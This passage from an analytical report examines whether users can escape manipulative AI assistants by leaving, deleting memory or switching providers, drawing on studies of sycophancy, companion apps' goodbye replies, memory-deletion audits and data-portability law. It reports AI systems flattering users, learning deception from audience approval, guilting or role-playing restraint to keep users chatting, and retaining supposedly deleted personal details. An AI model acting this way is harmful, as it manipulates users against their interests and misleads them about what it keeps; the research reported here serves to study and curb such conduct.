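The condition fails when providers share a bias. Non-negative weights can cancel opposite biases, but if every provider profits from longer conversations, every blend of their aims favours longer conversations too. Flattery may be one such bias, since all five models that Jain and colleagues tested were sycophantic even without any history. The theorem also assumes that providers care only about what Alice does, but a company that depends on subscriptions also cares a great deal about whether she does it with its product.

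### When the model changes after the trial

The guarantee for a user who picks one assistant after a trial assumes that the provider fixes the assistant's behaviour beforehand and does not change it later. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a trained model is static and expensive to replace. They concede that the assumption may fit less well as assistants retain more from one session to the next.

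A user who signed up for a five-year commitment, the term that most people on Gamstop choose, would probably spend most of it with models that did not exist during the trial. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except possibly the original, which Wu left out of the comparison. GPT-4o also changed during that time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to it, then withdrew the update because the model had become too flattering.

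A user who is free to leave can hold a new trial after each change. A provider that expects this can't make the user worse off by much more than the switching cost without losing them, at least if users notice what has changed. If the user is locked in, the provider can offer an excellent assistant during the trial and a worse one afterwards, and the theorem does not protect against that.

Bound users are still partly protected by other users' freedom to leave. If everyone has the same assistant, a provider that makes it worse for bound users will lose the others. But enforcing the commitment requires a record of who is bound, so the provider could give those users a worse assistant and leave everyone else's unchanged.

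### The departures from ChatGPT in 2026

The clearest recent example of users leaving an AI assistant came at the end of February 2026. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen safeguards on military use of Claude, and OpenAI then announced its own defence deal. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, they averaged 200% above the previous month's level. One-star reviews rose 775% on the Saturday, and Claude reached first place on Apple's US App Store.

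OpenAI responded within days. The contract as first published ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. A 2 March update to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new wording also covers personal data bought from commercial sources. According to OpenAI, the department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

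OpenAI seems to have made concessions under pressure, but they were fairly small, and the deal itself survived. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked the changes to a widespread backlash and noted that nobody had yet formally signed the new language. The Intercept (2026) found OpenAI's messaging muddled and thought it raised further questions about how far the company would go along with the government. No one can separate the effect of the uninstalls from that of the bad reviews and hostile press coverage that came with them.

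The departures were also small next to ChatGPT's size. Lee puts ChatGPT's daily US users at only 2% below the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's. By May, ChatGPT had a billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Removing an app is a weak form of exit, since the account and its memory remain and the user can return at any time.

ChatGPT was losing market share before the boycott. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows its share of daily US users among the top seven chatbot apps falling from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. In March, its share was 38.7% and Claude's daily users grew by 167%. Apptopia attributed ChatGPT's continued loss of daily users to increased competition. The boycott probably helped Claude a good deal, but it explains little of ChatGPT's decline over the year, since most of the lost share went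 to Gemini. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites falling by about 23 percentage points between June 2025 and May 2026, while Claude's rose by only about 7.

These figures do show that large numbers of people will act against an assistant's provider within a day, at least when they know what it has done. The defence contract was public and easy to object to, and, as in the earlier example's terms, the share of users who noticed was high. If an assistant gradually steered people towards its provider's interests, there would be no announcement for them to react to.

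### When users reward the wrong behaviour

Even users who are free to leave can only reward what they like, and they may like flattery or deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns from an audience's approval. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by GPT-4o mini, compared pairs of messages and chose the ones it preferred. The researchers then trained the models on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

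The trained models beat their original versions slightly more than half the time, with win rates of up to 57.5%. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for bad behaviour. With text feedback, the share of messages showing each problem changed as follows.

| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
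| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. In one example, the original sales pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. The trained model wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description did not support.

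Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly won more often, so some of the harm may be a side effect of the training rather than something the audience rewarded.

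El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. But nobody in the experiment bought a product and found out that the pitch was false. People who use an assistant every day have more chances to notice when it misleads them.

El and Zou's results also differ from the competition theorem on this point. Collina and colleagues assume that Alice can correctly judge how well each assistant would serve her, while El and Zou's audience had only the messages to judge by. Real users are somewhere in between, and probably closer to Alice when judging whether code runs than when judging advice about a family quarrel.

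When users misjudge an assistant, easy exit can make things worse. Suppose an honest assistant is worth 10 to a user, and a flattering rival is worth 8 but seems worth 12. If the trouble of switching subtracts 3, the rival seems to offer 9 and the user stays. If it subtracts only 1, the rival seems to offer 11, so the user moves to the worse assistant and the honest provider loses a customer because its assistant doesn't flatter.

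Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, which also did badly in both delusion studies discussed earlier. Users protested when GPT-5 replaced it. They may have had good reasons, since Wu found many posts about whether the replacement could do what GPT-4o had done for them, but their pressure led OpenAI to restore the riskier model. The April 2025 update is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI withdrew it for being too flattering.

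Users don't seem to move toward safer providers either. Gemini gained the most over the year, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse than GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*. Fortune (2026) reports that Grok's share of the app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the model that went along with Lee's delusions from the first message. Gemini's growth owes much to its place in Android and Google Search, so few people are likely to have chosen it for how it handles delusions, but this didn't stop them from choosing it either.

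Competition works against an assistant's promise to refuse to help a user gamble. When calm, someone who wants to stop gambling may well prefer the provider whose assistant will refuse most firmly, but on Saturday night the same person prefers whichever assistant will help with the bet. The user can switch within minutes to an assistant that never made the promise, so a provider that worries about losing users has a reason to make its assistant easy to talk out of refusing.

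## Why a manipulated user may not want to leave

Easy exit protects only users who want to leave, and a manipulative assistant can change what they want. Under the earlier condition, a user stays when $v \ge r - s$, where $v$ is the assistant's value, $r$ is the best rival's value, and $s$ is the switching cost. But people act on their own estimates of these values. An assistant can raise a user's estimate of $v$ through flattery and lower their estimate of $r$ by disparaging outside advice, as when ChatGPT told Brooks that his brother was mistaken. Attachment to the assistant also raises $s$ by making it painful to leave.

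Suppose an assistant is worth 4 to its user and a rival is worth 10, minus 3 for the trouble of switching. The user should leave, since 7 is more than 4. Now suppose flattery makes the assistant seem worth 6, and attachment makes leaving more painful, so the user subtracts 5 from the rival's value instead of 3. The user compares 6 with 5 and stays. Leaving would still have been better, even counting the pain of parting in full, because the assistant is really worth only 4.

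Easy exit could undo many good commitments while rescuing few manipulated users. A bettor who asked an assistant to hold them to a commitment can badly want to leave by week three, even though the assistant is doing exactly what they asked. But someone an assistant has flattered for months may never think of leaving.

Some manipulated users have doubts, as Brooks did throughout, so the objection is not decisive. A small delay matters more when a user's wish to leave is weaker. A user whose doubt lasts ten minutes can act on it if leaving takes two minutes. If leaving took 24 hours, like the wait at the end of a Gamstop exclusion, the doubt would have to last until the next day or come back.

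### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when someone tries to end a conversation with a companion app, which offers friendship, romance or emotional support. It does not cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

In one study, users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of those with the most engaged users. These users are therefore the most likely to give the app a chance to respond before they leave.

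The researchers then audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, as a contrast because they expected it not to manipulate. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot. The researchers then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, or 1,200 times in all. No real user wrote these goodbyes, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

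Two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish. The average is 37.4% without Flourish and 31% with it. The first version of the paper reported 43%, probably because it left out Chai as well, which makes the average 43.4%.

The companies may not have intended any of this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from the developers' instructions, from training that rewards engagement or from something else. Character.ai hosts millions of characters written by its users, and a possessive reply may suit a possessive character. Still, the result for Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

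### Staying without enjoying it

The researchers tested the effect of these replies in three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. They then had to send a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could end the conversation at once with a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

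In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary company's chatbot and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both experiments alongside those of the audit.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
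| Emotional neglect | Suggests that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Acts out stopping the user, for instance by grabbing an arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
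| Neutral reply | Accepts the goodbye | None | 0.23 | 46 |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Hinting at something worth staying for worked best. In the experiment, Jessie agreed to the goodbye but said there was one more thing to say first. People who received that reply sent an average of 3.60 more messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral reply, and stayed for 98 seconds rather than 16. The message counts are the basis for the paper's headline finding that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone kept talking after a neutral goodbye.

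Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. This fits with users pausing to scold the chatbot. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant, whose companion had just role-played grabbing their arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

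A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared a five-minute chat with a 15-minute one before the goodbye. The hint worked equally well after both. This tactic doesn't depend on anything the assistant has learned about the user, so a reset offers no protection against it.

The results on quitting help show how far the threat of exit restrains providers. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond made people want to leave the app more. The complaint about leaving too soon and the hint did not, although participants rated both as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would learn to drop the clumsiest tactics and keep the most effective one.

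Noticing the manipulation seems to help. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to stay because they were curious. Warning users about the manipulation may therefore protect them without changing how they leave.

These experiments concern leaving a conversation, and none measured whether anyone deleted an account, moved to another provider or came back the next day. The people who reported an intention to quit were reading about an app they had never used. De Freitas and colleagues also note that companion apps lose many of their users over time, so a plea at the end of a chat can't be keeping most people for long. The participants also had no reason of their own to leave Jessie. A user with a good reason might leave faster, and one who had talked to the same companion for a year might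 find leaving much harder.

### When approval is a poor warning

A user may not want to leave because they like what the assistant is doing. This obstacle is more common than pleas to stay, which most assistants don't make. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

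The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed the participant's actions, and the other disapproved of them. On a seven-point scale, people who got the endorsing version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right.

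Participants rated the endorsing chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality than the critical one's, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they called the two chatbots objective or fair about equally often. This supports the premise that users often can't tell when an assistant is serving them badly.

However, the experiment may overstate how much people prefer flattery to good advice. According to the preprint, the critical version was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some participants were probably in the right and had good reason to dislike a chatbot that blamed them. The experiment had no neutral version for comparison, and the researchers did not track which chatbot participants returned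 to.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude over a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, Claude's provider. The team looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the assistant's or lead the user to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had another copy of Claude rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

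The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, as when the assistant confirmed a user's belief that family members and government agencies were conspiring against them. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

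In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with at least a moderate risk of disempowering the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who rate conversations may be unusual, and a user may give a thumbs-up to a script for a difficult message before finding out how the recipient reacts. Sharma and colleagues also note that some people may simply want to defer to someone else. But a provider that uses such ratings in training would be teaching its assistant to disempower users more often. The researchers found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the disempowering one.

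Some users recognise the problem afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. A few had acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately. The figures would not include someone who realised a month later that the advice was bad and left without saying so. Easy exit would have worked for that person, and for anyone who switched in time, but the study can't show how many such people there are.

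In the same data, the most common pattern in cases of distorted belief was for users to seek confirmation and then build on it. An easy exit may mainly help such users find an assistant that agrees more readily.

### Attachment to a model or a persona

People can also stay because they have become fond of the assistant. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier study by De Freitas in which about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reported reactions similar to grief.

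The bond may depend on the user feeling needed as well as cared for, which would explain why some chatbots answer a goodbye by claiming to need the user. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if neglected. Children and adults grew attached to it although they knew it was not alive. In the experiment, claiming to need the user was the least effective of the five tactics, but people who had chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes still sent about four times as many messages after it as after a neutral reply. De Freitas and colleagues did not test the tactic on anyone with a long attachment.

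The conversations with Claude that showed signs of attachment also tended to have more disempowerment potential. Among conversations with such potential, those with strong attachment were more likely to show that the user had acted on a distorted belief or against their own values. These findings suggest that the users with the most to gain from leaving may also find it hardest. They don't show that attachment caused the harm, since loneliness or a crisis could produce both the attachment and the harm.

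The protests over GPT-4o show how attachment can weaken the threat of exit. Many users were fond of that particular model, and no rival could offer it. If they had moved to Claude or Gemini, they would have lost their old chats and still not had GPT-4o, so they had more reason to complain than to switch. Hirschman called this kind of attachment loyalty, and thought it could be useful because it keeps people in place long enough to press for improvements. In this case, it led users to press for the return of the riskier model.

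Attachment can also survive a reset. Some users are attached to a persona, a character with a settled name and manner that the assistant has developed over many conversations. Deleting the memory removes the persona from the assistant, but the user still remembers it and can describe it in a new chat, paste in parts of old conversations or load an exported memory into a rival assistant. A user can therefore switch providers and stay under the same influence, because the new assistant may carry on much as the old one did, as Gemini and Claude did with part of Brooks's conversation.

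Users can also form such attachments without being manipulated. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that companions can relieve loneliness by making people feel heard. An adult who knows that a companion is software, enjoys talking to it and wants to keep it has made an ordinary choice. People put up with a lot from old friends and familiar places without having been tricked. Sharma and colleagues likewise accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority.

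One way to tell a reasonable attachment from a manipulated one is to ask whether the user would still feel it after learning how it came about. Someone who stays to hear a chatbot's secret, but would leave if they learned that every user hears the same line, wants to stay only because they don't know this. Many GPT-4o users would probably pass this test, since they still wanted the model back after OpenAI had publicly linked it to unhealthy emotional reliance. But the test can fail in serious cases, because a user deep in a delusion may hear the explanation and dismiss it.

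A person with a reasonable attachment also loses nothing when leaving stays easy, because nobody makes them leave. But easy exit makes the bettor's promise less firm.

### Laws on ending a conversation

China legally requires some AI services to let users leave easily. According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, five government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Providers must give users a convenient way to leave and must not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. Users can also copy and delete their chats.

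The drafters clearly had goodbyes in mind, but the rules fit some of the six tactics better than others. A chatbot that ignores a goodbye and keeps talking is plainly continuing the interaction, and one that acts out grabbing the user's arm probably is too. A hint that there is one more thing to say is harder to judge, because the user can still close the window but stays out of curiosity. Unless regulators count such hints as obstruction, providers can comply with the rules and still use the most effective tactic to keep people talking.

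The rules are also meant to reach users who are not thinking of leaving. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, describes provisions that require providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to remind people that they are talking to an AI. Such prompts could give a user a moment to have doubts.

Deletion rights raise the opposite problem when someone else exercises them, because a user who wants to stay can be forced out. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* discusses a draft provision that let guardians request the deletion of a minor's chats. It describes a hypothetical 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years and loses the whole history because a parent sends an email. Forcing an attached user to leave does real harm, even when the parent is right about the companion.

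The Chinese rules cover only services that provide sustained emotional interaction in a human-like manner, according to Jiang (2026) in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. They exclude work assistants. That exclusion is sensible for a program that formats spreadsheets, but people also take their private troubles to general assistants such as Claude. Sharma and colleagues found the highest risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

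American states have mostly taken another approach. Just Security describes state law on companions as fragmented and centred on protecting children and preventing suicide. Over the past two years, legislators in nearly every state have introduced bills on chatbot safety, hundreds in all, and Karpas reports that most focus on transparency or disclosure. A typical bill requires chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A law that required nothing more would let a chatbot plead with a user to stay, as long as it had recently identified itself as an AI.

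Telling users that they are talking to an AI also seems to do little to reduce its influence. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Karpas interviewed, says that nearly all users already know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues supports this. The researchers showed people identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the replies less when they thought an AI wrote them, but flattery shifted their judgment just as much.

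American regulators could instead treat a manipulative goodbye as a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own interests. De Freitas and colleagues cite a definition by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which covers designs that obscure, subvert or impair consumer autonomy. A chatbot that role-plays holding the user back fits that definition fairly well. A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to share fits less well, because a company could argue that the user was free to go and merely wanted to hear the rest.

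## What deleting memory and switching achieve in practice

A user who decides to leave an assistant can delete what it has stored, switch to a rival, or do both. Deletion often removes less than it appears to. The material may disappear from the user's view while the assistant still uses it, or the assistant may lose access while the provider keeps a copy. For someone escaping manipulation, what the assistant can still use matters most, because a copy it cannot read has no effect on its replies.

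### What an assistant keeps, and where

A visible memory entry is a short note that the user can read and delete in the settings, such as "wants no help with betting until June". A past chat is a conversation transcript, which some assistants can search later. Internal memory is anything else an assistant retains about the user and can use, but that the settings don't show. If a user who had asked for no betting help for six months deleted both the entry and the chat, and the assistant still refused because the six months weren't up, internal memory would be the likely reason.

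Providers publish little about how their memory systems work, so outsiders have to infer what an assistant has stored from what it can still repeat. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika this way. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 sessions through free accounts belonging to two invented people. Each person had 83 attributes, from a date of birth to a history of drug use, which came up in ordinary requests such as help with an email. In a second version, the "user" pasted text that happened to contain words like "remember".

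The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the memory, and checked what was left. ChatGPT's visible memory showed 39.8% of the attributes. When they asked about each attribute by name, ChatGPT supplied 71.1% of them at least once. Averaged over the five assistants, asking by name revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than visible memory showed, and 25.5 points more after the pasted text. A user who empties the list in the settings may therefore wrongly believe that nothing remains.

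To test full deletion, the researchers deleted both chats and memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. They also asked indirectly, for example by setting a task that required the missing detail. Leakage is the share of replies that gave the true answer. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from the accounts without pasted text, and the last column averages both versions and both styles of question.

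| Assistant | Stored attributes missing from visible memory | Leakage to direct questions, memory kept | Leakage to direct questions, everything deleted | Average leakage after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31.3 points | 35.0% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 9.6 points | about 26% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 34.9 points | 24.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 30.1 points | 10.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
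| Claude | 0.0 points | 10.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Some of these answers could be lucky guesses. Putting the same questions to an account that had never learned anything about the person would test this, but Jarin and colleagues report no such control. They relied instead on giving their invented people unusual details, which works well for a passport number or a rare illness but less well for a relationship status or a job promotion, where the question reveals much of the answer. If guessing alone produced 3% correct answers, it could account for all of Claude's leakage and most of Gemini's, but little of ChatGPT's. After deletion, ChatGPT still gave ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa as answers, which are hard to guess.

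Other results suggest that the exact figures are unstable. Deletion barely changed Copilot's answers to direct questions in accounts without pasted text, but in accounts with pasted text, leakage fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers relied on the steps they had already used to delete its chats. Its leakage still dropped to zero, perhaps because more time had passed. The 48-hour wait is also short, since OpenAI allows itself 30 days to erase a deleted chat. Some of what leaked after two days might have gone after a month, but that would not help a user who wants unbiased advice two days after deleting everything.

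The audit also measured leftover facts about a person's life, and did not test whether they changed the assistant's advice. A leftover note about an illness is mainly a privacy problem, but a note that Brooks had made a mathematical breakthrough could have restarted the flattery, given how strongly a few stored words affected the models that Bensal and colleagues tested. Users escaping manipulation need the "functional deletion" that Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require, meaning that an assistant can no longer retrieve deleted information or use it in its replies and actions.

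### Deciding too late what to forget

Even perfect deletion helps only if users know what to delete, and they often did not choose what went into memory. Jarin and colleagues cite research on ChatGPT in which users had initiated only 4% of the memory entries.

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a survey that collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something. They sorted the information into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable moments and stigmatised activities as well as more conventional private matters. The survey can't show how common such regrets are, because everyone in it had had one.

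Xu and colleagues found that existing controls work badly for these people. Turning memory off for the whole account also discards what the user wants to keep. Deleting single entries requires finding them first. A temporary chat protects only users who choose it before they start, so it doesn't help anyone who regrets a disclosure halfway through. A manipulated user is even worse off, because they would have to suspect the assistant before it had done anything wrong.

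Their proposed remedy, FENCE, lets users pick categories once and then keeps every conversation that touches them out of memory. The assistant can still use the information during that conversation. In a small test of user experience, fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary after-the-fact deletion, and described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy. Filtering by topic is a limited defence against manipulation, however. It would not have caught ChatGPT praising Brooks's mathematics. For the bettor, a rule against remembering anything about gambling would also exclude the promise not to gamble, unless the bettor made an exception for it.

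### The deleted chats that a court preserved

For several months in 2025, OpenAI could not erase most of the ChatGPT conversations that users deleted. The New York Times and other news outlets were suing the company for copyright infringement, and in May federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve those conversations. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans for organisations.

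OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company said it would keep storing a limited set of data from April to September 2025. The set excludes conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. MLex reports that OpenAI must also keep preserving output from certain accounts that it and the news outlets agreed on.

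OpenAI probably still holds the 2025 data because the lawsuit is continuing. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the outlets asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs. The case was still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

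The order seriously violated what users expected from a delete button, but it probably did little to weaken deletion as a form of exit. OpenAI says it kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. If that is right, ChatGPT could not use them.

Today a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for security and legal duties, so another court order could suspend erasure again. It also exempts chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

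Deletion also doesn't undo training. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which Britain's data protection regulator accepts that erasing personal data from a model may require retraining or deleting the model. This matters less than it sounds for the person leaving, because one user's chats are a tiny part of what shapes a model.

### What the import and export tools move

Users who switch can take the assistant's notes about them and the transcripts of their chats. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their transcripts from the settings. Getting the notes and transcripts into a new assistant is harder.

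Gemini accepts both kinds. Users can upload up to five zip files of chats a day, each up to 5 GB, and continue old conversations. They can delete a single imported chat or a whole batch. Google may use imported chats to train its models, and only adults with personal accounts can use the tool. Google was still promoting both routes in November 2026, in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini*.

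Claude's import tool takes only a text summary, which Claude splits into separate memory entries that the user can review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The import will probably keep a preference for short emails but may drop the bettor's resolution. Users who leave Claude can copy their memory from the settings or ask Claude to write it out word for word.

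*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) names Google and Meta as the companies that accept chat files from other services, and mentions no import tool for ChatGPT. Someone moving to ChatGPT can still paste a summary into a chat and ask ChatGPT to remember it.

A summary contains only what the old assistant lists when the user asks. In the *FORGETMENOT* audit, ChatGPT listed 31.3% of the attributes when asked the general question "What do you remember about me?", less than half of what it produced when asked about attributes by name. Claude listed 6.0%, although its settings page showed 25.3%. Anthropic and Google supply more thorough prompts, which may do better. But internal memory can still stay behind without the user knowing. The old model also stays behind, along with its particular manner, which many GPT-4o users wanted to keep.

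The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a tool called Selective Memory that helps people choose which chats to take when they switch assistants. It reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, money and location. The user decides which conversations to keep, blacks out details and saves a clean file for the new service. The tool runs entirely on the user's own device, which matters because an export is a readable record of someone's private life. For now, users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. The group presents the tool as a demonstration to prompt AI companies to build something similar.

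Selective Memory protects privacy, but its keywords are poorly suited to detecting manipulation. They would probably flag a harmless question about a rash but miss three weeks of flattery about number theory. For someone leaving a manipulative assistant, its most useful feature is that it makes them look at each conversation before taking it with them.

### What European law guarantees

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a service and to transfer it to another. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that the right also covers data a service has observed about a person, but not data it has inferred or generated. The law rarely forces a company to build a working export button.

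This distinction is hard to apply to an assistant's memory. The bettor's message asking for help is data the user provided, and the times they open the app are data the provider observed. A note that the user "struggles with impulse control" is an inference, so the provider could argue that the right doesn't cover it. But many memory entries mix the user's words with the assistant's interpretation, and how the law should treat them is unsettled. The right also doesn't require the new provider to import the user's data. In the spring of 2026, Google's import tool was unavailable throughout the European Economic Area, so people who had this right could not use the tool to move their chats into Gemini.

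A provider that exported only what the law clearly covers could make sycophancy worse. The file would contain the user's opinions without the assistant's objections to them, and Bensal and colleagues attributed most of the sycophancy they found in stored notes to the loss of those objections.

So far the main providers have gone further and let people download whole conversations. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) calls this customary but doubts that it will last, because personal data is valuable and companies have a commercial reason to keep it. The Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes portability, argues in *AI & Data Portability* that good portability practices let an AI be personalised "without being a trap". But the data people move to a new assistant can include a delusion as well as useful information.

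### When the old memory comes along

Portability strengthens the threat of exit by lowering $s$, the switching cost in the earlier condition for staying, $v \ge r - s$. But imported memory can also lower $r$, the value of the new assistant, if it carries over the false beliefs or framing that the user needed to escape.

Suppose a manipulative assistant is really worth 4 to its user, and a rival would be worth 10 after a clean start, before subtracting what the user loses by switching. Starting from nothing loses 3 in context, which leaves 7. Importing everything reduces that loss to 1, but the old framing makes the rival worth only 6, which leaves 5. If the user can identify the harmful entries and leave them out, the total loss from switching is 2, which leaves 8. If the old memory contains nothing harmful, importing everything is best, because it leaves 9.

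A full import can still be worthwhile for a user who has been manipulated. If this user had years of work in the old assistant and would lose 7 by starting from nothing, they would be left with 3 and would be better off staying. With the import they get 5, so they leave. They can delete entries from the new assistant later, when the old one can no longer argue against it. This is a strong reason not to restrict portability in the name of protecting users.

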